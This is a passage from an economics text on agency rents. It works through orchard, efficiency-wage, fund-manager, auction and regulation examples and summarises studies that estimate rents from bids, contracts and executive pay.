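| 100 | 70 | Yes | 60 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 38 | Yes | 28 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 48 | 28.4 | No | 19.2 | 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 40 | 22 | No | 16 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 | 8 | No | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Care is worth its cost whenever a good crop is worth more than 25, but the owner will pay for it only if a good crop is worth at least 50. Between those values, the grower earns no rent because the owner doesn't pay him to take care. A zero rent therefore doesn't show that delegation is working well. Someone looking only at rents would think the orchard was better run at a crop value of 48 than at 60, although the owner loses almost as much at 48 and nobody gains from that loss.

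### Why rivals don't bid the rent away

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised this question in an online discussion of agency theory. He reasoned that agents competing for a job should accept lower and lower wages until none of them has any rent left. A rent that survives only because there is too little competition would be better described as a monopoly rent.

Suppose a hundred identical growers want the job, and one offers to take care of the trees for a success wage of 15. If he kept his word, he would gain $0.8 \times 15 - 10 = 2$, which is better than having no work. But once hired, he could gain $0.4 \times 15 = 6$ by neglecting the trees. The owner foresees this and turns him down, because she would keep only $0.4 \times 85 = 34$ if she hired him, compared with 60 if she paid somebody 25. The other 99 growers can't undercut the wage of 25 either, because none of them can credibly promise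 to take care of the trees for less.

The owner has many growers to choose from, so the rent is not a monopoly rent. Wei Dai was right that some models have hidden effort and no rent, but in the standard models of that kind, the agent can lose money.

Competition eliminates the rent if the growers can bid for the job with cash. Suppose one of them pays the owner 10 in advance and then receives 25 for a good crop. He expects to gain nothing, but he has as much reason to take care as before, because he can't recover the fee whatever he does. The owner keeps $60 + 10 = 70$. After the fee, the grower gains 15 if the crop is good and loses 10 if it fails, as in the contract for a grower who could bear losses. If he has only 4, he can pay only that much and keeps a rent of 6.

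Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied this idea to officials who might take bribes. In their scheme, the government pays officials enough to deter bribe-taking and recovers the cost by charging them an entrance fee when they take up the post.

### When dismissal is the only penalty

Many employers can't measure what each worker produces, so they can't pay for results as the orchard owner does. But they can dismiss a worker they catch shirking. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) worked out what happens when every employer relies on this threat. In their model, all workers are identical, all firms are identical, and a worker who loses his job stays unemployed until another firm hires him.

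Let $e$ be the monthly cost of effort and $q$ the monthly rate at which a firm catches a shirker. Let $V_E$ be the value to the worker of having a job, counting everything he expects to earn in the future, and $V_U$ the value of being unemployed. During a short period $dt$, a worker who shirks saves himself $e\,dt$ in effort and runs a risk of $q\,dt$ of losing $V_E - V_U$. He will work only if

$$V_E - V_U \ge \frac{e}{q}.$$

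The left side is his agency rent, since unemployment is his outside option. If effort costs 10 a month and a firm takes five months on average to catch a shirker, the detection rate is 0.2 a month and the job has to be worth at least 50 more than unemployment. A smaller penalty, such as a pay cut, would not work, because a worker whose pay had fallen would shirk again.

Both $e/q$ and the orchard's gap of $c/(p_H - p_L)$ equal the cost of effort divided by how much effort raises the chance of keeping the job or getting a good crop. But the grower's rent is smaller than the gap, because careful growers sometimes have a bad crop and go unpaid. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the whole gap is rent, because a firm never mistakes an honest worker for a shirker and can do no worse to a shirker than send him back to his outside option.

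A firm has to pay enough to make the job worth that much. If $z$ is the unemployment benefit, $b$ the rate at which workers leave their jobs for other reasons, $u$ the unemployment rate and $r$ the interest rate, the lowest wage at which people work is

$$w = z + e + \frac{e}{q}\left(\frac{b}{u} + r\right).$$

Suppose there is no unemployment benefit, 2 percent of workers leave their jobs each month, and interest is small enough to ignore. The wage has to be 20 if unemployment is 10 percent, 30 if it is 5 percent, and 60 if it is 2 percent. With full employment, no wage would be high enough, because a worker who lost his job could immediately get another.

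An efficiency wage is a wage that a firm sets above the market-clearing level to get better work. A firm may pay more than others so that its workers have more to lose if they are dismissed. When every firm does this, that difference disappears, but higher wages also lead firms to hire fewer people, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly. The unemployed would work for less than the going wage, but like the grower who asks for 15, they can't credibly promise not to shirk.

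This rent comes with an efficiency loss. When unemployment is 10 percent, a firm stops hiring once an extra worker would produce less than 20, although his effort would cost him only 10. Acemoglu (2024) points out in *Efficiency Wages* that there is also an opposite effect, because each firm that hires somebody reduces unemployment and forces other firms to pay more. In the basic model the first effect is larger, so unemployment is too high to maximise output net of effort. A wage subsidy funded by a tax on profits would increase output, but it would make the firms' owners worse off unless the workers owned the firms.

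### Could workers buy their jobs?

Carmichael objected in 1985 that unemployed workers in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model would be willing to pay a fee to get a job. Firms could raise the fee until a worker was no better off with a job than without one, which would eliminate both the rent and involuntary unemployment. On this view, Shapiro and Stiglitz's results come from the kind of contract they chose to consider. The argument also applies to a bond, a deposit that the worker loses if the firm catches him shirking.

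In their original paper, Shapiro and Stiglitz gave two reasons why bonds might fail, one of which is that workers may not have the money. Borrowing doesn't solve this, because a worker who can go bankrupt has little to fear from losing a bond bought with borrowed money. Acemoglu points out that this creates a problem for the wage subsidy. If workers owned the firms, everyone could benefit from the subsidy, but those workers would also have enough income to post bonds, so it would be unclear why they needed the subsidy.

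The other reason, which they considered more fundamental, is that the firm might cheat. An employer who holds a bond of 50 can keep it by falsely accusing the worker of shirking. A court can't easily tell who is right, so the worker would have to trust the firm. In the orchard, the court can see whether there is a crop, so only a shortage of cash can preserve the grower's rent.

Akerlof and Katz (1986), in *Do Deferred Wages Dominate Involuntary Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device?*, doubted that employers' dishonesty was the main obstacle, because many firms care about their reputations. They cite a study in which three quarters of pensioners received at least one increase between 1973 and 1979, often from firms with no legal obligation to pay it. In their model, firms are honest, but workers pay nothing up front, presumably because they can't borrow the money. They show that even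 with honest firms, holding back part of a worker's early pay is generally not a perfect substitute for a bond.

Workers rarely paid to get a job. As a sign of how rare this was, Akerlof and Katz cited a newspaper report that the airline TWA charged trainee flight attendants between 250 and 1,000 dollars for a course. But the rarity of fees doesn't by itself show that jobs carry rents, because nobody would pay for a job without rents either. It supports the efficiency-wage account only where there are other reasons to think that workers can shirk and that firms have trouble catching them.

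MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) gave a more general answer to Carmichael that didn't assume any particular form of contract. They worked out every pattern of pay and performance that a firm and a worker could keep up without a court because each would be worse off breaking the arrangement. Shapiro and Stiglitz's outcome, with its rents and involuntary unemployment, is only one such arrangement.

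## What makes rents larger or smaller?

The orchard owner had to leave her penniless grower a rent of 10 to get him to take care of the trees. Another way to write the formula for that rent is

$$R = \frac{c}{p_H/p_L - 1}.$$

The rent depends on the cost of care and on how many times more likely a good crop is with care than without it. Anything that makes a good crop stronger evidence of care reduces the rent the owner must pay for care. But the rent she actually pays can rise, because she may change what she asks for.

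### Monitoring, luck and money

Suppose an inspector always passes a well-kept orchard and passes a neglected one two times out of three. If the owner pays only for a good crop from an orchard that passed, a payment of 18.75 is enough to make the grower take care. The grower then expects to receive 15, so his rent falls from 10 to 5. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, where the rent is $e/q$, a firm that catches shirkers twice as fast also halves the rent.

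If a good crop is worth only 40, the inspector instead raises the grower's rent. Without him, the owner prefers to let the grower neglect the trees, and she keeps 16. With him, she can get care for 15 and keep 17, before the inspector's fee. The grower's rent rises from 0 to 5, while the owner's agency loss falls from 6 to 5. Free information can't hurt an owner who can ignore it, but it can raise or lower the rent.

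Luck raises the rent needed to get care if it mainly helps growers who neglect their trees. Hail that destroys one good crop in four, whether or not the grower took care, doesn't change the rent. It lowers the chance of a good crop to 0.6 with care and 0.3 without. The owner has to raise the reward to 33.33, but the grower collects it less often, and his rent is still 10 because care still doubles the chance of a good crop. Suppose instead that good weather raised the chance of a good crop to 0.6 without care and left it at 0.8 with care. The owner would then have to leave the grower a rent of 30 to get care. With a crop worth 100, she would rather let him neglect the trees, and his rent would be zero.

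The hail matters more for the grower who dislikes risk but can bear losses. It raises the premium he needs from 1 to about 2.7, although he earns no rent in either case.

When effort is hidden, each unit of cash that the grower can put at risk reduces his rent by one. A better outside option also reduces his rent one for one. If he could gain 4 elsewhere, his pay would stay the same but his rent would fall to 6. Neither result holds in every model. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, a worker's savings don't reduce his rent if he can't trust the firm with a bond. A low-cost miller who already knows his cost keeps his rent of 8 however rich he is, unless the baker can make payments depend on outside evidence about that cost.

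### Competition and complexity

Competition reliably reduces rents when agents have private information about their costs or valuations. In the auction with values between 0 and 100, a bidder with a value of 80 expects to gain 32 against one rival and about 6.6 against four. But more rivals do not change the rent of a grower who has no cash and whose effort is hidden.

The effect of complexity depends on what makes the job complex. If care takes twice as much effort, the grower's rent doubles to 20, provided the owner still wants care. If complexity makes costs harder to guess, the rent may rise and then fall. For example, if the low-cost miller's cost stays at 2 a tonne and the high cost exceeds it by 1, 2, 3 or 4, the low-cost miller's rent is 6, 8, 6 or 0, respectively. The rent eventually falls because the baker orders less from a high-cost miller as the gap widens, and nothing once it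 reaches 4.

Giving one agent several tasks can reduce his rent. *Bounds on the welfare loss from moral hazard with limited liability* (Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues, 2016) uses a model by Laux (2001) in which one agent carries out identical tasks with independent results. If we apply this model to two orchards, the owner pays the grower 41.67 if both crops are good and nothing otherwise. The grower expects to receive 26.67 for effort that costs him 20, so his rent is 6.67. Two growers with one orchard each would have earned a total rent of 20. A single grower who neglects both orchards has only a 16 percent chance of two good crops, so two successes are much stronger evidence of care than one.

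### Longer relationships and deferred pay

A second season can reduce rents, just as a second orchard can. Suppose the owner offers the grower a second season only if his first crop is good. That season is worth a rent of 10 to him, so she can pay him 15 for a good first crop instead of 25. His rent over the two seasons is then 10 in total. If the first crop fails, which happens one time in five, she has to hire somebody else, who also earns a rent of 10. She therefore expects to give up 12 in rents over the two seasons instead of 20.

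This saving occurs only with hidden effort. If a low-cost miller's cost stays the same in both years, two years of orders are like one order of twice the size, so his rent doubles.

Biais and Landier (2020), in *Endogenous Agency Problems and the Dynamics of Rents*, argue that the saving from long contracts can raise rents across a whole market. In their model, agents choose how complex their skills are, which affects how hard the agents are to supervise. The argument is simplest in the paper's first version, *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents* (2013), where complexity adds nothing to output.

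Each generation has one investor and one fund manager, who both live for two periods. The investor could manage her own capital, but a manager would earn her more, $R$ per period. Before they meet, he chooses how opaque his methods will be, and he can't change this later. If his opacity is $b$, he can leave at the end of a period with his contacts and know-how and make $\delta b R$ for himself, where $\delta$ is at most 1. Biais and Landier show that a manager who can secretly shirk creates the same problem.

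Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be his wages in the two periods, and let $\beta$ be the value today of 1 paid next period. He stays in the second period if

$$w_2 \ge \delta b R,$$

and he stays in the first if

$$w_1 + \beta w_2 \ge \delta b R.$$

The investor can satisfy both conditions at a present cost of $\delta b R$, for example by paying $(1-\beta)\delta bR$ now and $\delta bR$ later. A one-period contract would cost her the same, because the wage that keeps him from leaving in the second period also gives him a reason to stay in the first.

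For example, let $\beta$ be one half and $\delta$ be 1. Capital earns 125 a period with a manager and 100 without. A manager with an opacity of 8 percent could make 10 by leaving. The investor pays him 5 now and 10 later, which is worth 10 today. If she hired a different, equally skilled manager each period, she would pay 10 now and 10 later, which is worth 15 today.

An old manager has only one period left, so investors can't save money on him in this way, and he competes less strongly with a young manager. Suppose the previous generation chose an opacity of 4 percent, so that an old manager costs 5. An investor who turns down a young manager can hire the old one now, but next period she will need someone else. The cheapest replacement will be the young manager she turned down, and she will have to pay him the full amount he could make by leaving. If his opacity is 8 percent, this plan costs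 her 5 now and 10 later, or 10 in present value. Hiring him for both periods would also cost 10, so he can be twice as opaque as the old manager and still get the job.

The next generation can do the same to him. In general, opacity grows by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$ per generation until investors would do as well managing their own money. The table assumes that acquiring skills of opacity $b$ costs a manager $25b$.

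| Generation | Opacity | Present value of pay | Cost of acquiring the skills | Manager's rent | Investor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 5 | 1 | 4 | 182.5 |
| 2 | 8% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 177.5 |
| 3 | 16% | 20 | 4 | 16 | 167.5 |
| 4 | 30% | 37.5 | 7.5 | 30 | 150 |

With a manager whose methods were completely transparent, the investor would have kept 187.5. By the fourth generation, she keeps 150, what she would have earned without him. Her agency loss is 37.5, of which 30 is the manager's rent and 7.5 is wasted on skills that produce nothing.

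Deferring more pay than necessary speeds this up. The first investor doesn't mind whether she pays her manager 2.5 now and 5 later or nothing now and 10 later. But anyone poaching him in his second period has to match the wage he is waiting for. If that wage is 10 instead of 5, the next young manager can choose an opacity of 16 percent instead of 8. Each investor's choice of when to pay therefore imposes a cost on later investors. Biais and Landier propose a limit on deferral and call it Pareto-improving, meaning that someone would gain and nobody would lose, but in their model later managers would lose some of their rents.

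### Occasional crackdowns

Biais and Landier also consider a regulator who caps opacity and bars any manager she catches exceeding the cap. An inspection that managers think unlikely has no effect, so she has to inspect with a high probability or not at all. After a crackdown, opacity rises only gradually, because each generation still has to compete with its predecessor. The best policy can therefore be to leave managers alone for a while and then inspect intensively for one generation.

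Suppose inspecting a generation with certainty costs 10, and the regulator sets the cap at 4 percent. If she enforces the cap in every generation, a manager who broke it could get away with 6 percent, so she has to inspect with a probability of one third. If she enforces it only in every second generation, the manager is more tempted to break it, so she has to inspect with a probability of five ninths, but in half as many generations.

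| Crackdown | Average inspection cost | Average cost of acquiring skills | Total waste per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every generation | 3.3 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Every second generation | 2.8 | 1.25 | 4.0 |
| Every third generation | 2.4 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| Never | 0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

The last row gives the waste once opacity has reached its maximum. The table omits rents because the regulator treats them as transfers. If inspection cost less than 4.5, she would do best to enforce the cap on every generation, and if it cost more than about 24, she would do best never to inspect. In the same model, a tax on managers' income can stop the rise, but only if it also covers what a manager makes by walking out. The 2018 revision, *Endogenous agency problems and the dynamics of rents*, leaves out the regulator.

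### How far the result holds

In the 2018 revision, complexity also makes managers more productive, up to a point. Complexity starts at the level investors prefer and goes past the level that is best for society. Deferring pay to the second period adds no cost for investors only if managers are as patient as investors. Less patient managers value deferred pay at less than it costs investors.

The most fragile assumption concerns managers of the same age. Investors can't see how complex a young manager's skills are until they meet him, and each further search costs them something. However small that cost, an investor who expects all young managers to be alike has no reason to keep looking, so a young manager can't win business by being slightly simpler than the others. If searching is free, other outcomes become possible, including one where competition holds complexity at the level investors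 prefer. The argument is therefore weaker wherever a manager can prove that his methods are simple before meeting investors.

Other changes affect how quickly opacity and rents grow. If one manager in five leaves the market after his first period, opacity in the example grows by two thirds per generation instead of doubling. Rents jump to their maximum immediately if managers have all the bargaining power, or if experience makes a manager more than twice as productive. In the second case, a young investor gains so much from keeping her own manager that his predecessors no longer compete with him.

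As evidence, Biais and Landier point to the rise of pay in finance and to their own comparison of 180 American industries between 2010 and 2016. Executives' pay grew faster in industries where the average number of functions per executive rose more, and where the word "complex" became more common in annual reports. It grew more slowly where turnover was higher. They do not claim that complexity caused the increases, and neither measure of complexity alone accounts for more than 7 percent of the variation between industries. Executives with more functions may be paid more simply because they are more able. In Laux's model, adding functions would reduce the rent per task if each function had its own measurable result.

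### Is there a ceiling on the loss?

In Biais and Landier's model, rents stop rising when the investor would do as well on her own. Other economists and computer scientists have looked for limits on rents that depend on only a few features of the job.

Balmaceda and colleagues study contracts where effort is hidden and the agent can't pay for bad results. They show that the joint surplus in the first best is at most the joint surplus under the contract the principal chooses, multiplied by the number of effort levels available to the agent. The agent in the orchard has two effort levels, so the first-best surplus is at most twice the actual one.

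In the orchard example, the grower's rent equals what a careless grower would expect to collect, which is a 40% chance of receiving 25. Care is worth its cost only if a good crop is worth at least 25, so the rent can't exceed the value of a neglected orchard. An owner who pays for care therefore keeps at least the first-best surplus minus that value. If she prefers neglect, the neglected orchard must be worth at least as much to her as what she would keep by paying for care, so it must be worth at least half the first-best surplus.

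A tighter limit on the ratio of first-best to actual surplus uses the probabilities of the best result. For two effort levels, the limit is $1 + (p_H - p_L)/p_H$, or 1.5 in the orchard. The orchard's ratio approaches this limit as the value of a good crop rises toward 50. Just below 50, the first-best surplus is almost 30, but the owner lets the grower neglect the trees, so the actual surplus is almost 20. For any number of effort levels, the ratio is at most $1 + \ln(r)$, where $r$ is the probability of the best result under the highest effort divided by its probability under the lowest.

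These ratios measure only the efficiency loss. If a good crop is worth 100, the ratio is 1, although the owner loses 10 in rent. The proofs also assume that higher effort makes better results relatively more likely. When there are more than two possible results, they further assume that raising the chance of success by a given amount never becomes less costly as effort increases. The best contract in this model pays only for the best result, which the authors consider implausible when results can take many values.

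In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) compare the principal's payoff under the best contract of any kind with her payoff under the best linear contract, which gives the agent a fixed share of the revenue. In one of their examples, an agent can produce 1 at no cost or 3 at a cost of 4/3. The best contract pays him 4/3 for producing 3 and nothing otherwise, which leaves the principal 5/3. Under a linear contract, he would need two thirds of the revenue to choose the costly action, leaving the principal only 1.

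Dütting and colleagues prove that when an agent has $n$ possible actions, the best linear contract gives the principal at least $1/n$ of the first-best surplus. Her agency loss, including the agent's rent, is therefore at most the rest of that surplus, and no other contract can give her more than $n$ times as much as the best linear one. If every action has an expected revenue between 1 and 8, she can secure at least a sixth of the first-best surplus, however many actions there are. A similar limit depends on the range of costs. Having few possible results does not ensure a limit, because with only three, the best contract can give her arbitrarily many times as much as the best linear one.

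A worst-case bound limits the owner's loss but doesn't predict it. In the orchard, she loses at most a third of the first-best surplus, and that much only if a good crop is worth 50. If it is worth 100 she loses a seventh, and if it is worth 1,000 she loses little more than one percent. The bound also becomes less informative as the number of actions grows, since a worker with a hundred ways of doing his job might in principle leave his employer with one percent of the surplus. Balmaceda and colleagues have to construct jobs in which each step up in effort multiplies the chance of the best result to get close to such losses. Dütting and colleagues note that a linear contract does very badly only when there are many actions and both revenues and costs vary enormously.

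There is also some theoretical evidence that the bad cases are unusual. *Approximate Optimality of Linear Contracts Under Uncertainty* (2022) considers a principal who is unsure what kind of agent she faces. If she is uncertain enough, a linear contract gives her close to the largest achievable surplus. To find the size of the loss in actual jobs, researchers would still have to measure the costs and probabilities it depends on.

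The ceilings also depend on what the agent can do. Both assume that the principal knows all his possible actions and that none of them can bring her negative revenue. For example, neither model covers a grower who might damage the owner's house as well as lose her crop.

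## How are rents estimated from bids, contracts and pay?

Records often include an agent's bids, contracts and pay, but seldom his costs or effort. In structural estimation, an economist models how the principal and the agent behave, estimates the hidden costs or effort that would have led them to do what the records show, and uses those estimates to calculate the rent.

Suppose an economist sees the baker offering 24 for 8 tonnes or 16 for 4, and sees some millers take each order, but doesn't know what milling costs them. If there are two types of miller and the baker chose the offers that suit her best, a high-cost miller just breaks even on the small order, so his cost must be 4 a tonne. A low-cost miller gains equally from either order, so the 4 extra tonnes must cost him the extra 8 he receives, or 2 a tonne. Milling 8 tonnes therefore costs him 16, and his rent is 8. The economist can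 infer this rent from the offers only because the baker chose the best ones for her.

Estimating rents from auctions requires weaker assumptions about the principal. The economist has to assume that the bidders bid as well as they could, but not that the buyer chose the best way to buy.

### Recovering a cost from a bid

Suppose a road authority gives a repair job to the lowest of $n$ bidders and pays that contractor his bid. Each contractor knows his own cost $c$. Let $G(b)$ be the probability that any one rival bids $b$ or less, and $g(b)$ the density of bids at $b$. A contractor who bids $b$ wins only if all his rivals bid more, so he expects to gain

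$$(b-c)\,[1-G(b)]^{n-1}.$$

If he bids a little more, he earns more when he wins but wins less often. At his best bid the two effects cancel, which gives

$$c = b - \frac{1-G(b)}{(n-1)\,g(b)}.$$

The fraction is the contractor's markup. It is large where bids are sparse and shrinks as the number of bidders grows, as *Structural Models of Auctions* notes for the equivalent formula in a sale. If few rivals bid close to $b$, the contractor can ask slightly more with little risk of losing the job.

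The economist can't see $c$, but can estimate everything on the right-hand side from past bids. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First‐price Auctions*, turned this into a practical method for sales, where the highest bidder wins. They show that the bids and the number of bidders are enough to recover the distribution of bidders' private values, without assuming that it follows a particular formula. The economist first estimates $G$ and $g$ from the bids in many similar auctions, then puts each bid into the formula to calculate that bidder's value, or in procurement, their cost.

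To check the formula, suppose each contractor's cost for the repair is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 million dollars. Each contractor's best bid is his cost $c$ plus $(1-c)/n$. A contractor with a cost of 0.4 million bids 0.7 million against one rival and 0.52 million against four. With two bidders, the bids are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, so their density is 2, and 60 percent of them are above 0.7. The formula gives a markup of $0.6/2 = 0.3$, and subtracting it from the bid gives the cost of 0.4. With five bidders, the bids are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, so their density is 1.25, and 60 percent are above 0.52. The markup is $0.6/(4 \times 1.25) = 0.12$, which again gives a cost of 0.4.

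The markup is what a contractor gains if he wins. His rent is what he expects to gain when he bids:

| Bidders | Bid at a cost of $400,000 | Markup | Chance of winning | Expected rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $700,000 | $300,000 | 60% | $180,000 |
| 5 | $520,000 | $120,000 | 13% | $16,000 |

Averaged over all possible costs, a contractor's rent is about $167,000 with two bidders and $33,000 with five. If each of the five also had to spend $30,000 preparing a bid before he knew his cost, his average rent would fall to about $3,000, but the winner's average markup would still be about $167,000. Reported markups can therefore make entering a trade look much more profitable than it is.

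The density $g$ is usually the hardest part to estimate, and errors in it distort the markup. If the estimated density is 20 percent too low, the markup comes out 25 percent too high. The recovered costs can be used to check the model, which implies that a contractor with a higher cost always bids more. If the recovered costs don't rise with the bids, the model is wrong.

The formula also holds only for bidders who are indifferent to risk. A risk-averse contractor will accept a smaller markup to improve his chances of winning, so the formula will overstate his gain. If his utility from a gain is the square root of the gain, his true markup is half what the formula gives. Campo, Guerre and colleagues, in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders*, estimate bidders' attitudes to risk along with their values, and test whether bidders in United States Forest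 Service timber sales were indifferent to risk. Collusion can cause the opposite error. If contractors secretly agree who will win, the losing bids only look like competition, and the formula can greatly understate the winner's markup, some of which is monopoly rent.

### Differences that only the bidders see

Reiss and Wolak (2007) pay particular attention in *Structural Econometric Modeling* to where the unobserved quantities in a structural model come from. Their source matters a great deal in highway auctions, because contractors visit a site that the economist usually hasn't seen.

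Suppose two contractors bid for each of many repair jobs. On an easy site, each contractor's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from $90,000 to $110,000, and bids range from $100,000 to $110,000. On a hard site, costs and bids are 20 percent higher, so bids range from $120,000 to $132,000. The contractors know which kind of site each job is on. A contractor who bids $105,000 on an easy site has a cost of $100,000 and a markup of $5,000.

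An economist who can't tell the sites apart pools the bids from equal numbers of each kind. Three-quarters of the pooled bids lie above $105,000, instead of half, and bids around that figure are half as dense. The formula now gives a markup of $15,000. The economist has mistaken the difference between sites for uncertainty about the rival, and so thinks the contractor could safely have asked for more. The built-in check doesn't reveal the error, because the recovered costs still rise with the bids.

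The error is detectable because the two bids for a site are always either both low or both high. Krasnokutskaya (2004), in *Identification and Estimation in Highway Procurement Auctions Under Unobserved Auction Heterogeneity*, uses this pattern to correct the estimate. She assumes that each contractor's cost is a common factor, which all the bidders know, multiplied by an individual factor, which only that contractor knows. If the common factor doubles, so does every bid. She can therefore use what two bids in the same auction share to estimate the common factor, and treat the rest as private information.

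She applied this to highway maintenance projects that the Michigan Department of Transportation auctioned between February 1997 and December 2003. She estimates an average markup over cost of about 7 percent. For the same bids, the standard model, which assumes private and independent costs, gives 15 percent. A model that attributes the similarity of bids to correlated private costs gives 11 percent. These estimates exceed hers by $61,000 and $33,000, respectively.

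She also estimates a 28 percent chance that the job goes to a contractor who doesn't have the lowest cost, which is inefficient. This can happen because contractors differ in ways their rivals can see, so two contractors with the same cost can bid differently.

These numbers are sensitive to the details of the estimation. The 2004 draft attributes 25 percent of the variation in costs to private information in its abstract and 15 percent in its introduction. The published version, *Identification and Estimation of Auction Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Krasnokutskaya 2011), puts the share at 34 percent. A larger share would normally mean larger rents, so the 7 percent in the draft may be too low. Krasnokutskaya's correction works only if the common and individual factors are unrelated. If hard sites favour contractors with special equipment, for example, it can't separate the two.

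Even a good estimate of rents from auctions may not apply to other contracts. Gagnepain, in *Structural Models in Transportation Economics*, explains that auctions suit projects that a buyer can specify accurately in advance, while negotiation can work better for complex projects that will need changes. The average markup on auctioned road repairs is therefore a poor guide to the rent on a negotiated tunnel contract.

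### Regulated firms

A regulated monopolist has no rival bidders, so economists have to infer its private information from its costs, output and contract terms. This requires a model of the regulator as well as the firm.

Wolak (1994), in *An Econometric Analysis of the Asymmetric Information, Regulator-Utility Interaction*, estimated two models of how California regulates its larger water companies, the Class A utilities. In the first, the regulator sees each company's private information about its production process, while in the second she knows only how that information is distributed across companies. Both models assume a particular formula for the technology and a regulator who chooses the best policy given what she knows. The second model described the companies' costs and output better.

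Wolak then used the estimates to calculate the losses caused by the regulator's lack of information. Production costs rose by a "noticeable, but not overwhelming" percentage, and the larger harm was to consumers, who got less water than they would have with an informed regulator. This fits Baron and Myerson's theory, in which a regulator restricts output to reduce the rents of low-cost firms. Both figures measure efficiency losses, not the companies' rents. They could also be wrong if the companies sold less water for a reason outside the model, such as a drought, because Wolak's method could attribute the reduction to private information.

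Gagnepain and Ivaldi (2002), in *Incentive regulatory policies*, did not assume that the regulators had chosen their contracts well. They studied 59 urban transport networks from 1985 to 1993 in French cities of more than 100,000 people, excluding Paris, Lyon and Marseille. In each city, a local authority hired one operator and either reimbursed its costs under a cost-plus contract or paid it a set subsidy under a fixed-price contract. With a fixed price, the operator kept any savings and bore any overrun.

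In their model, problems such as traffic or conflicts with drivers, which the operator understands better than the authority does, make a network need more labour than it should. Managers can offset this with effort, such as training and monitoring drivers. An operator on a cost-plus contract gains nothing from such effort and makes none. An operator on a fixed-price contract adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it saves. The difference in costs between the two kinds of contract, after adjusting for size, wages and other prices, therefore shows how costly effort is.

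Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimate that a typical network's average cost is 4 percent lower under a fixed-price contract. In the unadjusted figures, average costs are 30 percent higher under fixed-price contracts, which they attribute to differences in scale.

These estimates let them calculate the rent that an operator would earn under the best contract an imperfectly informed authority could offer. If $\theta$ is his inefficiency, $\bar\theta$ the highest inefficiency the authority thinks possible, and $\psi'(e)$ the cost to him of a little more effort, the rent is

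$$U(\theta) = \int_{\theta}^{\bar\theta} \psi'(e(\tau))\,d\tau.$$

This is the same integral as the miller's, but with the marginal cost of effort in place of output, because a more efficient operator can match a less efficient one's costs with less effort.

The results they report for individual cities are changes in social welfare, in millions of francs:

| City | Contract in use | Gain from the best contract if the authority knows only the range of inefficiency | Gain if it knows the operator's exact inefficiency |
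|---|---|---|---|
| Bordeaux | Cost-plus | 24.8 | 32.9 |
| Rennes | Cost-plus | 7.4 | 11.2 |
| Toulouse | Fixed-price | −3.2 | 6.2 |
| Lille | Fixed-price | −11.5 | 0.0 |
| Caen | Fixed-price | −3.6 | 0.0 |

Bordeaux could gain 24.8 million even with a very poorly informed authority, but Lille's contract already does as well as a perfectly informed authority could. Gagnepain and Ivaldi infer that authorities with fixed-price contracts probably know their operators better.

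The Bordeaux figure measures the loss from effort the operator doesn't make, not his rent. In the model, an operator on a cost-plus contract has no reason to make that effort and earns no rent. When an operator does earn a rent, welfare falls by less than the amount taxpayers pay him. Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimate that raising a franc in taxes costs society an extra 0.40 francs on average, ranging from 0.17 to 0.73 across cities. When they work out the best contract, they therefore treat a rent of 10 million francs as a transfer that lowers welfare by about 4 million, because of the taxes needed to pay it.

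The 4 percent saving would be smaller if efficient networks tended to get fixed-price contracts, because part of the difference would then come from the networks themselves. Gagnepain and Ivaldi argue that history determined the contracts, since authorities renewed them automatically until 1993 and only 1.1 percent of the arrangements changed type during the nine years. They test whether inefficiency is distributed differently under the two types and report no significant difference, but their printed figures leave some doubt. Letting the distributions differ raises the average log-likelihood, a measure of fit, from 0.594 to 0.601 over 531 observations, an increase that would be significant at the 5 percent level in the usual likelihood-ratio test. They also assume that a network's inefficiency never changes, which they call "clearly a restrictive assumption".

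Both studies rely on specific formulas for the technology, and Gagnepain and Ivaldi also chose formulas for the burden of effort and the spread of inefficiency. Perrigne and Vuong (2011), in *Nonparametric Identification of a Contract Model With Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, show that such formulas aren't always necessary. They use Laffont and Tirole's 1986 model, in which a firm's cost depends on both its hidden efficiency and its hidden effort. If the regulator offers the best possible set of contracts, firms with different efficiency choose different terms, so a firm's choice reveals its efficiency much as a bid reveals a contractor's cost. With enough data on these choices, an economist could recover demand, costs, the burden of effort and the distribution of efficiency, and calculate the rents from them. To recover the extra social cost of tax money, the economist also needs an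 instrument, meaning something that shifts that cost without directly affecting the rest of the model.

Perrigne and Vuong's result concerns what could be learned from data in principle, so it gives no figure for any firm's rent. It also relies on the assumption that regulation is optimal, which lets them avoid assuming the formulas. Gagnepain and Ivaldi assume the formulas instead, so they don't need regulation to be optimal.

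### Executives

Executives' pay depends heavily on company results, and executives usually dislike risk. In the standard model for such an agent, the participation constraint binds, as it did for the orchard grower who disliked risk, so the agent earns no rent. Studies that use this model estimate what hidden effort costs shareholders, but they can't test whether executives earn a rent.

Margiotta and Miller (2000), in *Managerial Compensation and the Cost of Moral Hazard*, separate three quantities that are easy to confuse under the word "cost": what shareholders would lose if the manager pursued his own interests instead of theirs, what he would gain by doing so, and what shareholders would pay to observe his effort perfectly.

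In the orchard, neglect lowers the expected value of the crop by 40. Neglect is worth 11 to the grower, because he would need a fixed payment of that size to give it up. Because the owner can't observe him, she has to pay him 12 on average instead of 11, so perfect monitoring would be worth 1 to her.

Margiotta and Miller similarly estimate that ignoring moral hazard would cost shareholders of American companies far more than the extra pay needed to deal with it. In a 2009 paper, Gayle and Miller asked whether moral hazard had grown, using data from two separate periods spanning sixty years. They conclude that the growth of companies explains most of the rise in executives' pay and in its variability. Conflicts of interest are more costly in a larger firm, so pay has to depend more on results.

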